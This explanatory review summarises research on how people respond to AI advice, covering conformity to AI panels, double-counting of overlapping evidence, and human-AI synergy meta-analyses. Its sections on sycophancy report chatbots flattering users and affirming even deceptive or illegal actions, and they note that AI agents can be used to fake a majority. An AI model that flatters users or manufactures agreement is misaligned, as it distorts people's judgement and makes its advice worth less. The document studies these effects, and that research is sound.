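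Researchers usually attribute such over-reliance to people's confidence in the AI or their wish to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson propose normative pressure as a third cause. They argue that people are reluctant to contradict algorithms because algorithms have legitimacy in workplaces and society. A worker who labels images for a client might follow the AI's recommendation because they think it is the answer the client expects, much as some of Asch's participants went along with the group to avoid spoiling his results.

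There are three pieces of evidence for this. The workers did not need the AI's information, since they could classify the images themselves. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for part of the conformity. Workers also conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life.

Each of these findings has another possible explanation. Workers who can do a task perfectly may still stop looking closely when an answer is already on the screen. The discomfort measure may pick up doubt as well as social unease, because someone who suspects that the AI saw something they missed would also be uncomfortable disagreeing with it. The effect of real-life impact resembles that of the Swiss francs and suggests that some workers had the right answer and gave it up when little depended on it, but people also look harder when more is at stake, so differences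 in effort could explain the result too. Normative pressure is consistent with all three findings, but the evidence for it would be stronger if Liel and Zalmanson had varied the pressure itself, for example by telling some workers that nobody would see whether they had agreed with the AI.

Social pressure can also push people away from an AI. In an online experiment, Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that participants disregarded AI recommendations because they worried about how others would see them, even though others' opinions didn't affect their pay. They did worse as a result. Whether social pressure leads people to follow an AI or ignore it may therefore depend on what they believe their audience approves of, such as following the client's tool or thinking for themselves.

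### Robots in place of the group

Researchers tried Asch's method with robots before they studied chatbots. Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues recreated his line experiment with robots in 2014, and two years later Clay Beckner and colleagues reported that people conformed to humans but not to humanoid robots when forming English past tenses. Tsuchiya and Baba, summarising this research, report that people conformed less to robots and virtual avatars than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but that informational conformity to robots was stronger on uncertain tasks, such as estimating emotions. Normative conformity was generally weaker than with humans, though it could increase when the robots looked or behaved more like people.

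The robot results seem to conflict with Liel and Zalmanson's, whose workers followed an algorithm more than they followed humans on an easy task. The machine's role may explain the difference. In his 1956 monograph, Asch described the participant as answering just after "a group of equals" had given a wrong judgement. The robots took the place of those equals, but people may not regard a robot as an equal. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants conformed more to a majority from their own group. Liel and Zalmanson's AI gave recommendations as part of the job, which is closer to the role of a supervisor or an official reference book than to that of a fellow worker.

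### Panels of one, three and five AIs

A single AI cannot form a majority, so Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of advisers. In their main study, 260 people each judged 50 profiles in one of three prediction tasks (income, reoffending or dating). They saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. The predictions appeared one after another, each with a short explanation written by GPT-4o.

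People were slightly more accurate with three AIs than with one in two of the tasks. In the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and in the dating task the medians were 68% and 64%. There was no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

Whether the AIs were unanimous significantly affected how often people switched to the majority's answer, but the number of AIs did not. The table gives the switch rate and the relative self-reliance (RSR), both measured against the majority's answer.

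| AIs for and against the majority's answer | Switch rate: income | Switch rate: reoffending | Switch rate: dating | RSR: income | RSR: reoffending | RSR: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 54% | 33% | 43% | 49% | 73% | 56% |
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% | 20% | 58% | 44% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% | 51% | 50% | 62% |
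| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% | 68% | 84% | 67% |

With three-AI panels on the income task, people kept their own right answer in 21% of cases when a wrong panel was unanimous and in 60% when it was split (RSR). They also accepted right advice more often from unanimous panels, with a RAIR of 90% against 46%. The two rates sum to 111% for unanimous panels and 106% for split ones, but in the other two tasks the sum was lower for unanimous panels. Unanimity made people follow the panel more whether it was right or wrong, and there is little sign that it made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

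When only unanimous panels are counted, switch rates rise by 20 to 30 points from one AI to three and by 2 to 11 points from three to five. Errors in Asch's experiments followed a similar curve. However, Tsuchiya and Baba's panels were unanimous when the AIs happened to agree, not by random assignment, and the AIs may agree more often on profiles with obvious clues.

When one of five AIs dissented, the switch rate fell by 29 points in the reoffending task, 23 in the dating task and 14 in the income task, but only the first two drops were significant. People's accuracy still improved after advice from these panels in all three tasks. After a 3–2 split, accuracy did not improve in any task, and confidence fell significantly in the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissent eases the pressure to conform, while a near-even split confuses people.

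Dissenters also eased the pressure to conform in Asch's experiments, where participants chose among three lines. A dissenter could therefore disagree with both the majority and the participant. This let Asch show that breaking unanimity helps even if the dissenter is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, however, had only two answers, so whenever participants disagreed with the majority, any dissenting AI agreed with them. They could have switched less often because the social pressure was weaker or because their own answer had one more vote.

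### Felt pressure or counted votes

Tsuchiya and Baba's questionnaire helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Participants rated the pressure they felt from the AIs on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rating was between 1.1 and 1.6 in every condition and did not grow with the size of the panel. This suggests that most people did not feel pushed, but people may not be good judges of this, since Asch's yielding participants all underestimated how often they had conformed.

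Among people who saw a single AI, switching did not correlate significantly with felt pressure or with the AI's perceived intelligence. Among those who saw several, switching correlated significantly with felt pressure in the reoffending task with five AIs (0.42), and with perceived intelligence in the income task with five AIs (0.48) and the reoffending task with three (0.43). Tsuchiya and Baba take the pressure result as a sign of normative conformity and the intelligence results as signs of informational conformity. But chance alone would produce about one significant result among 18 correlations, and these three follow no clear pattern across tasks or panel sizes.

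The researchers then gave three-AI panels faces, names and a conversational tone to strengthen their social influence, and showed them to another 88 people. Switch rates in the three tasks were 63%, 41% and 52%, compared with 64%, 40% and 45% for the plain panels, and none of the differences was significant. In the income task, people who felt more pressure switched more often with the human-like panel but not with the plain one, though the average pressure rating was no higher for the human-like panel.

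Participants also answered from their own computers, with no group to hear them disagree. Asch's version with written answers suggests that most normative conformity disappears in such conditions. The design was therefore better suited to finding informational conformity, and the evidence mostly suggests that the conformity was informational.

### How much agreement among AIs is worth

Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If someone who is right 64% of the time, also independently, disagrees with all three, the AIs are right about 88% of the time, so that person should switch to their answer nearly every time.

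Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes/no questions. They all came from a single larger model trained on the same 500 cases, so they were not independent. Three independent AIs of this accuracy would be unanimous in 37% of cases. In the income task, people's final answers matched the majority's 97% of the time when three AIs were unanimous, 73% when they were split and 89% overall, which implies that about two-thirds of the panels were unanimous. The extra agreement came largely from AIs making the same predictions for the same reasons, and it was less informative than it seemed.

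The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often the panel was right when a person disagreed with it. With three unanimous AIs in the income task, people ended up right in 57% of disagreements. Given a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 21%, the panel must have been right in about 52% of them. The same calculation for five unanimous AIs gives about 46%. A panel that is right most of the time overall can still be right in only about half of disagreements if the cases it gets right are mostly ones that people also get right. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are averages over participants, some of whom had few disagreements. Still, they are far from the 88% that independence would imply, and people who switched in 84% or 88% of disagreements gained almost nothing by switching.

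This also weakens one of Tsuchiya and Baba's arguments that people were conforming. They argue that if people were simply counting votes, accuracy would have kept rising with the number of AIs, and it did not. But when the additional AIs largely repeat the others, even people who count votes carefully would gain little accuracy from them.

Agreement among AIs is even weaker evidence that an answer is right if they have seen one another's answers. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested moved towards a majority's answer to some degree, whether or not its initial answer was right, and did so more when it was uncertain. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses a measure close to Asch's, counting how often a model that answers a question correctly by itself gives the majority's wrong answer after seeing it. If AIs confer before advising someone, part of their agreement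 may come from this kind of copying. Tsuchiya and Baba add that a manipulator can create an "artificial majority" of AI agents far more easily than one of human advisers.

### Several agents on questions of opinion

When a question has no right answer, agreement among advisers is harder to treat as evidence. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants discussed social issues with one or several AI agents, which agreed or disagreed with the participant's position. People who talked to several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' views. Tsuchiya and Baba describe an earlier finding, also on societal issues, that users treated AI as a tool for calculation or search and did not regard agreement among agents as a sign of reliability. If so, the agents' influence on opinions would be mainly normative, the reverse of what Tsuchiya and Baba found for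 predictions.

A simpler explanation is that several agents can give more arguments than one, and people may have changed their opinions because they heard more reasons. Groups of people, however, can shift stated opinions without giving any reasons. In Franzen and Mader's experiment, where the others only said yes or no, 72% of participants agreed that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the group had said yes, and 29% when it had said no. The average difference over five political questions was 38 percentage points. Because those participants answered in front of the group, they may have kept their own opinions to themselves.

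### One or several advisers, human or AI

None of these experiments compares a group of AIs with an equally large group of people on the same task. Ayato Kitadai and Yasuhiro Nakamoto registered a plan for such a comparison, scheduled for February 2026, in *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice* (2026). In their design, participants look at a picture for about ten seconds, say how many apples or other objects it contained, and then receive advice from one human, several humans, one AI or several AIs. The four pictures are of a kind that AIs often get wrong. The main outcome is whether participants change their answer. The registration contains no results.

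The design could show whether adding advisers matters more when they are people, as normative conformity to human groups would predict, but only if the effect is large. Kitadai and Nakamoto calculate that with 60 people per condition in the laboratory, they could detect a difference of 23 to 24 points between two conditions. Comparing the effect of extra humans with the effect of extra AIs involves all four conditions, so by the same reasoning the gap would have to be about 33 points for them to detect it. They also assign whole sessions to conditions, about three to each, so a difference between sessions could look like an effect of the advice.

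Ten seconds may also be too short for people to be sure of their count. Unsure participants have good reason to listen to either kind of adviser, so a changed answer could mean that they gave in to pressure or that they accepted what looked like better information.

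## What happens when the AI agrees with the user?

The switch rate, RAIR and RSR only count cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the invented example of 100 hotel reviews, they leave out the 14 that the reader and the AI both get wrong. In those cases, the reader sees that the AI agrees and keeps the wrong answer.

The AI's agreement with a wrong answer makes little difference in the usual experiment, because participants can only keep or change their answer, and most would have kept it anyway. At work, someone unsure about a review could look up the reviewer's other posts or ask a colleague. If the AI's agreement persuades them not to check, they miss an error they might have caught alone. Tsuchiya and Baba observed that confidence rose after advice, which could discourage checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) also cites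 earlier work in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. To measure this effect, an experiment would have to let participants check their answers and count how often they do so with and without the AI.

### How much the AI's agreement is worth

Agreement between an AI and the user, like agreement among several AIs, is stronger evidence that an answer is right when they reached it independently. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree in 58%. When they agree, they are right 84.5% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). If the AI merely repeats the person's answer, they always agree, and the chance of being right stays at 70%.

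The table adds a case in between, in which the AI repeats the person's answer half the time and works independently the other half.

| How the AI reaches its answer | How often it agrees | Chance that both are right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 58% | 84.5% |
| Repeats the person half the time | 79% | 75.3% |
| Always repeats the person | 100% | 70% |

The AI is right 70% of the time in all three rows, so its accuracy would not show which kind of adviser it is. How often it agrees with the user is a better clue. Two independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time should disagree on 42% of questions, so a user whose AI almost never disagrees has reason to suspect that it is adding little.

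### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is economists' term for the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how this mistake affects people who receive AI advice. In the model, the person and the AI each have a set of cues about a yes/no question. For a physics question, the cues might be the relevant principle and the memory of similar problems. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

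Two traits describe the person. Awareness ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who allows for it correctly. Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence divided by the weight a perfectly rational person with the same awareness would give it, so a value below 1 means too little trust.

Correlation neglect can turn a right decision into a wrong one when the AI repeats only part of what the person knows. Suppose a doctor thinks a fracture is 50% likely before seeing any evidence. An X-ray then favours a fracture by 2 to 1, and a physical examination favours no fracture by 3 to 1. Together they give odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance of a fracture. An AI sees only the X-ray and gives odds of 2 to 1. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, the odds become 4 to 3, or 57%, and the doctor diagnoses a fracture although the AI has added no new evidence.

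In the model, someone with no awareness can become less accurate with the AI than alone if

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

AI advice makes someone who gives it full weight less accurate only if the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence and the AI is too weak for its new evidence to make up for the double-counting. Take a person who is right 70% of the time alone, gives the AI full weight and already has 90% of its evidence. By the paper's formulas, any AI that is less than about 68% accurate makes this person less accurate. The loss is small, peaking at about 0.8 percentage points when the AI is right 61% of the time.

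The loss in accuracy is small because people who double-count usually reach the same decision as before, only with more confidence. If the AI always repeats the person's answer, accuracy does not fall at all, but a person who thinks the AI is independent believes their chance of being right is 84.5% when it is 70%. A doctor who orders another test whenever the chance of error exceeds 20% would order one when deciding alone but skip it after hearing the AI agree.

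An earlier model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers numerical estimates. For someone who neglects the overlap, the expected error is

1 / *T* + 2 × *λ* × *a* / *T*²

where *λ* is the overlap, *a* is the precision of the AI's information, and *T* is the total precision of the AI's information, the person's own and any prior knowledge. Set the person's own precision at 1 and assume no prior knowledge, so that the error alone is also 1. An equally precise, independent AI halves the error, and one that overlaps completely leaves it at 1. An AI with a third of the person's precision and complete overlap raises it to 1.125, the worst case for complete overlap.

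### What workers did with real AI answers

Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 315 of these workers, who gave a first answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers.

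Accuracy rose from 61.2% before the AI's response to 82.4% after it. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the rational weight (estimated trust 0.285, confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). The overlap was low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. By subject, it was about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

These workers were therefore far from the conditions in which the model predicts harm. With a trust of 0.285, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before an AI could make even a completely unaware person less accurate. The data are also inconsistent with complete unawareness, although they do not show how aware the workers were. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's announcement of the study, presents as a key finding that even the most capable AI won't make people more accurate if they don't realise it is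 telling them what they already know. This can happen in the model but has not been observed in these data. In the same announcement, which Life Science Network (2026) republished, co-author Amine Bennouna compares an AI that repeats the user's thinking to an echo chamber.

The estimate of trust is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw only one conversation, so they could not know that the AI would get one question right 48 times out of 50 and another only 20 times. Workers may seem to trust the AI too little partly because they lacked this information. A simulated rule that used the AI's record on each question followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for workers, and was 2.6 points more accurate. With Llama, the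 same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad answers.

Finally, the analysis concerns which answer workers chose. Workers mostly keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, so the data provide little evidence about whether the agreement made them too confident.

### An AI that takes the user's side

An AI may also agree because the user has told it their opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. A fully sycophantic AI corresponds to the last row of the table, because its answer depends on the user's.

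Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). According to Neuroscience News' *How AI "Sycophancy" Warps Human Judgment*, the comparison used posts from the Reddit forum "Am I The Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. These strangers may be harsher than friends would be, so the gap between a chatbot and someone the user would normally ask could be smaller.

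Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. According to the website Summarised Essays (2026), two experiments with 1,604 people in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a 25% rise in how right participants thought they were and a 28% fall in how likely they were to make amends. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

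The Decoder reports that two proposed remedies did not work. Making the chatbot's tone neutral and machine-like did not significantly change how much participants thought they were at fault or how willing they were to resolve the conflict. Telling them that the response came from an AI did not protect them either.

These experiments cannot show that participants judged themselves wrongly, because the researchers had no correct answer to compare their judgments with. The usual measures of reliance would also miss the effect, because participants became surer of their own view rather than switching to the AI's. The conversations were also brief. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved in the research, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people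 interact with a model. If so, the experiments may understate the effect on regular users.

### Thirty decisions with an agreeable chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether sycophancy also distorts choices. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". On each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning.

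The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If the chatbot had simply reinforced people's leanings, the two groups' choices would have moved further apart.

| Condition | Gap between the two groups' choices (standard deviations) |
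|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot instead narrowed the gap between the groups by about a fifth. The more sycophantic one, which drew 77% of its considerations from the participant's side, made no significant difference compared with no chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart.

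Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised points that people had overlooked, even though it leaned towards the user. The 38% of considerations that opposed the participant's leaning may have mattered most, since people are more likely to have missed those. On tasks with a right answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. This makes it less likely that the groups moved closer together because the chatbot confused people. For decisions that depend on taste or morals, a smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily an improvement.

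The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but it reduced errors by less on tasks with a right answer. The difference in errors was not always significant. An AI that agrees without adding information would be expected to produce this pattern.

The results seem to conflict with those in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the preprint compared a sycophantic AI with one instructed to be the opposite, which does not show what would have happened without an AI. Their own participants ended up about 0.1 standard deviations closer to their initial leaning with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. So in both studies, more sycophancy helped people keep their initial view.

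The tasks also differ in what information the chatbot has. Given the rules of a savings decision, it can point out what the user has missed, but when a user describes a quarrel, it has only what that side chose to tell it. A sycophantic answer probably does more harm when the user is the AI's only source of information.

People seem to like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred the sycophantic AI, but participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as agreeable as users want. They also tested 54 other models and found a similar average level of sycophancy, with no clear rise over time.

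### Choosing an adviser that agrees

If people can choose their adviser, they may choose one that shares their views. Park and colleagues tested this with 121 people in the United States and Britain and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. The researchers used a questionnaire about each person's values to work out which option best matched those values. Participants then read replies from three chatbots and chose which one they would ask about a similar decision.

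| Chatbot | Decision it recommended | Reasons it gave | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons match | The other option | The participant's values | 40% |
| Both match | The option the values favour | The participant's values | 31% |
| Decision matches | The option the values favour | The competing value | 29% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser that presents an alternative while arguing from values they share. But the researchers did not ask participants which option they preferred, and values predict this imperfectly. Only one of the three chatbots recommended the option that the questionnaire did not predict. If participants always chose a chatbot that agreed with their own decision, and that decision matched the questionnaire's prediction in 60% of cases, this chatbot would get 40% of the choices and the other two would share 60%. That is almost exactly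 the observed result, so the data also fit a preference for chatbots that agree with the user.

The preference for the chatbot that only shared their reasons also disappeared when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks. Its 8-point lead over the chatbot that matched them on both became a 6-point deficit. The change was statistically significant, but the deficit itself was not. The share of participants who wanted none of the three chatbots was 12% when the chatbot would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

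If people look for an adviser that agrees with them, its agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time asks up to five independent AIs, each also right 70% of the time, and stops at the first that agrees. They will find agreement 99.8% of the time when they are right and 83.2% of the time when they are wrong. Knowing only that one of the AIs agreed therefore raises the chance that the person is right from 70% to about 74%. If the person had asked only one AI and it had agreed, the chance would be 84.5%.

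## Does a person with AI advice do better than either alone?

An AI that reaches its answer independently can correct a person's mistakes, and the person can in principle correct the AI's. To test whether the pair does better than either alone, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the experiments that did so.

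### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of an AI or several measures of success, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

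Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). The table shows how the second difference varied with the kind of experiment.

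| Experiments | Person with AI compared with the better of the two (*g*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended answers) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall average depends on which experiments researchers ran. Given the second and third rows, experiments in which the AI was better must carry about 70% of the weight. If the AI had been better in every experiment, the average would have been closer to −0.54. Individual results also differed far more than chance would explain.

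The comparison is strict because researchers know after an experiment whether the person or the AI did better alone. An organisation choosing between them in advance may not know, and if it chooses wrongly, it could do worse than the two together.

The gain over people alone was largest, at 0.74, in experiments where the AI was better than the person. There, the pair closed a little over half of the gap between the person's performance and the AI's. An AI that outperforms people therefore helps them most, but is also the hardest for them to improve on.

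The result for creation tasks is less certain, because it rests on only 34 comparisons and the gain is not statistically significant. The difference between creation and decision tasks is significant, however. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing mixes parts that need a person's ideas with routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each do the whole job.

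Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change either measure. Many researchers had expected these features to help people spot the AI's errors.

There was no sign that journals had favoured studies that found synergy. But smaller studies tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the 0.64 estimate may be somewhat too high.

### Knowing which answers to reject

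One experiment in the sample used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird images, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

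The two results required different amounts of skill. Someone who scores 55% alone and follows the AI in a random 78% of disagreements will end up at 69%, so the hotel-review result is no evidence that people could tell good advice from bad. In the bird task, switching to the AI's answer at random can only lower a score of 81%, so to reach 90%, participants must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

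Habit may also explain part of the pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as medical images, news headlines and online reviews. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong.

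If people behaved exactly like this in both of the earlier tasks, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would score about 81% on the bird images, roughly what they score alone, and 63% on the hotel reviews, 10 points below the AI. Mostly keeping their own answers does little harm when people are more accurate than the AI, but a lot when the AI is more accurate. This habit could therefore explain why people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone in experiments where the AI was better, even if they judged its advice as well as people did in experiments where the AI was worse. It does not explain a gain as large as the one on the bird images.

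### Why a stronger AI leaves less to add

As an AI becomes more accurate, it disputes fewer of a person's right answers and corrects more of their wrong ones. The table shows how quickly this happens for someone who is right on 70 of 100 questions, assuming that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's. The last two columns give the share of the AI's corrections that the person must accept to beat the AI, first if they keep all their right answers and then if they give up half of the right answers that the AI disputes.

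| AI's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Must accept, if no right answers given up | Must accept, if half given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 21 | more than 0% | more than 50% |
| 80% | 14 | 24 | more than 42% | more than 71% |
| 90% | 7 | 27 | more than 74% | more than 87% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 28.5 | more than 88% | more than 94% |

The people in Berger's datasets accepted 34% of corrections, so they could not match even the 80% AI. Assuming unrelated errors also overstates how well the pair would do, since hard questions tend to be hard for both the person and the AI.

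Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could still improve on a newer model. They gave questions on science, long texts, factual claims and deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 16% if their errors had been unrelated.

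A perfect method of choosing between the two answers would thus have scored about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried to get close to that score by using the people's answer when the model's confidence was low. Their best method scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, a difference far too small for the study to distinguish from zero. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to use the people's answer.

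On the questions where the model was least confident, people also saw its two most likely answers, with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had got wrong. People mostly improved by accepting the model's right answers.

In ChatBench, the experiment with workers answering multiple-choice questions, the workers also had less to add when the AI was stronger. Kong and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers who used it, while workers who used the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as that model alone. The workers gave both models' answers about the same weight, so the difference came mainly from the models.

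These results come from lay people answering questions that have an answer key and that the AI can read in full. Specialists might catch more errors. A person can also know things the AI has not been told, such as what a client said on the phone, and a more capable model does not by itself remove that advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues add that it may be worth including a person to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls slightly. Their analysis leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone.

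### Does the finding hold for generative AI?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the 2024 sample predates the leading language models and consists mostly of classification systems. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

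The loss is larger than the 0.23 reported in 2024, as one would expect if AI now outperforms people more often. But the intervals overlap widely, and the loss falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. So the data show that synergy is still absent on average, but not that it has become rarer with generative AI.

The synergy figure also comes from far fewer experiments than the augmentation figure, because only 54 of the 451 measured how the AI performed alone. The other 88% can show that people did better with the AI's help, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done alone.

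Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the new data, though they had made no clear difference in the 2024 results. The larger gains don't necessarily mean that explanations help people catch the AI's errors. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations only led people to accept correct advice more often, which is enough to increase the gain over people alone when the AI is good.

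AI agents did almost every step of the new analysis, from finding papers to copying their numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step. They also had a model from another company check samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures. These checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably reflects models weaker than the best current ones.

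### Few participants had a chance to learn

If synergy depends on knowing which answers to reject, people need a way to learn where the AI goes wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave participants no such way. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback on each case, and none of those compared feedback with no feedback.

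Without feedback, the average result for people with AI advice, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was −0.17 (credible interval −0.37 to 0.00). With feedback, it was +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). The estimated difference was 0.34, but the evidence for it is weak, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not.

The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations are useful mainly to people who can find out when the explained answer is wrong. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

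The positive figure comes from 24 of the 370 comparisons. No study varied feedback, so those that offered it may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the moderators in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. They still call for experiments that assign feedback at random.

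Feedback can also improve results without producing synergy. Someone who learns only that the AI is usually better will copy it and match its score. To beat the AI, they would need clues about when it errs. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to side with a better AI over time only when such clues were available.

Some decisions never produce the feedback that participants received in these studies. A loan officer, for example, does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

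### Dividing the work or answering separately

Usually the AI advises and the person decides, so the person has to judge the AI's advice, which people do poorly. Another approach is to divide the work so that each does the part they do better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in new experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

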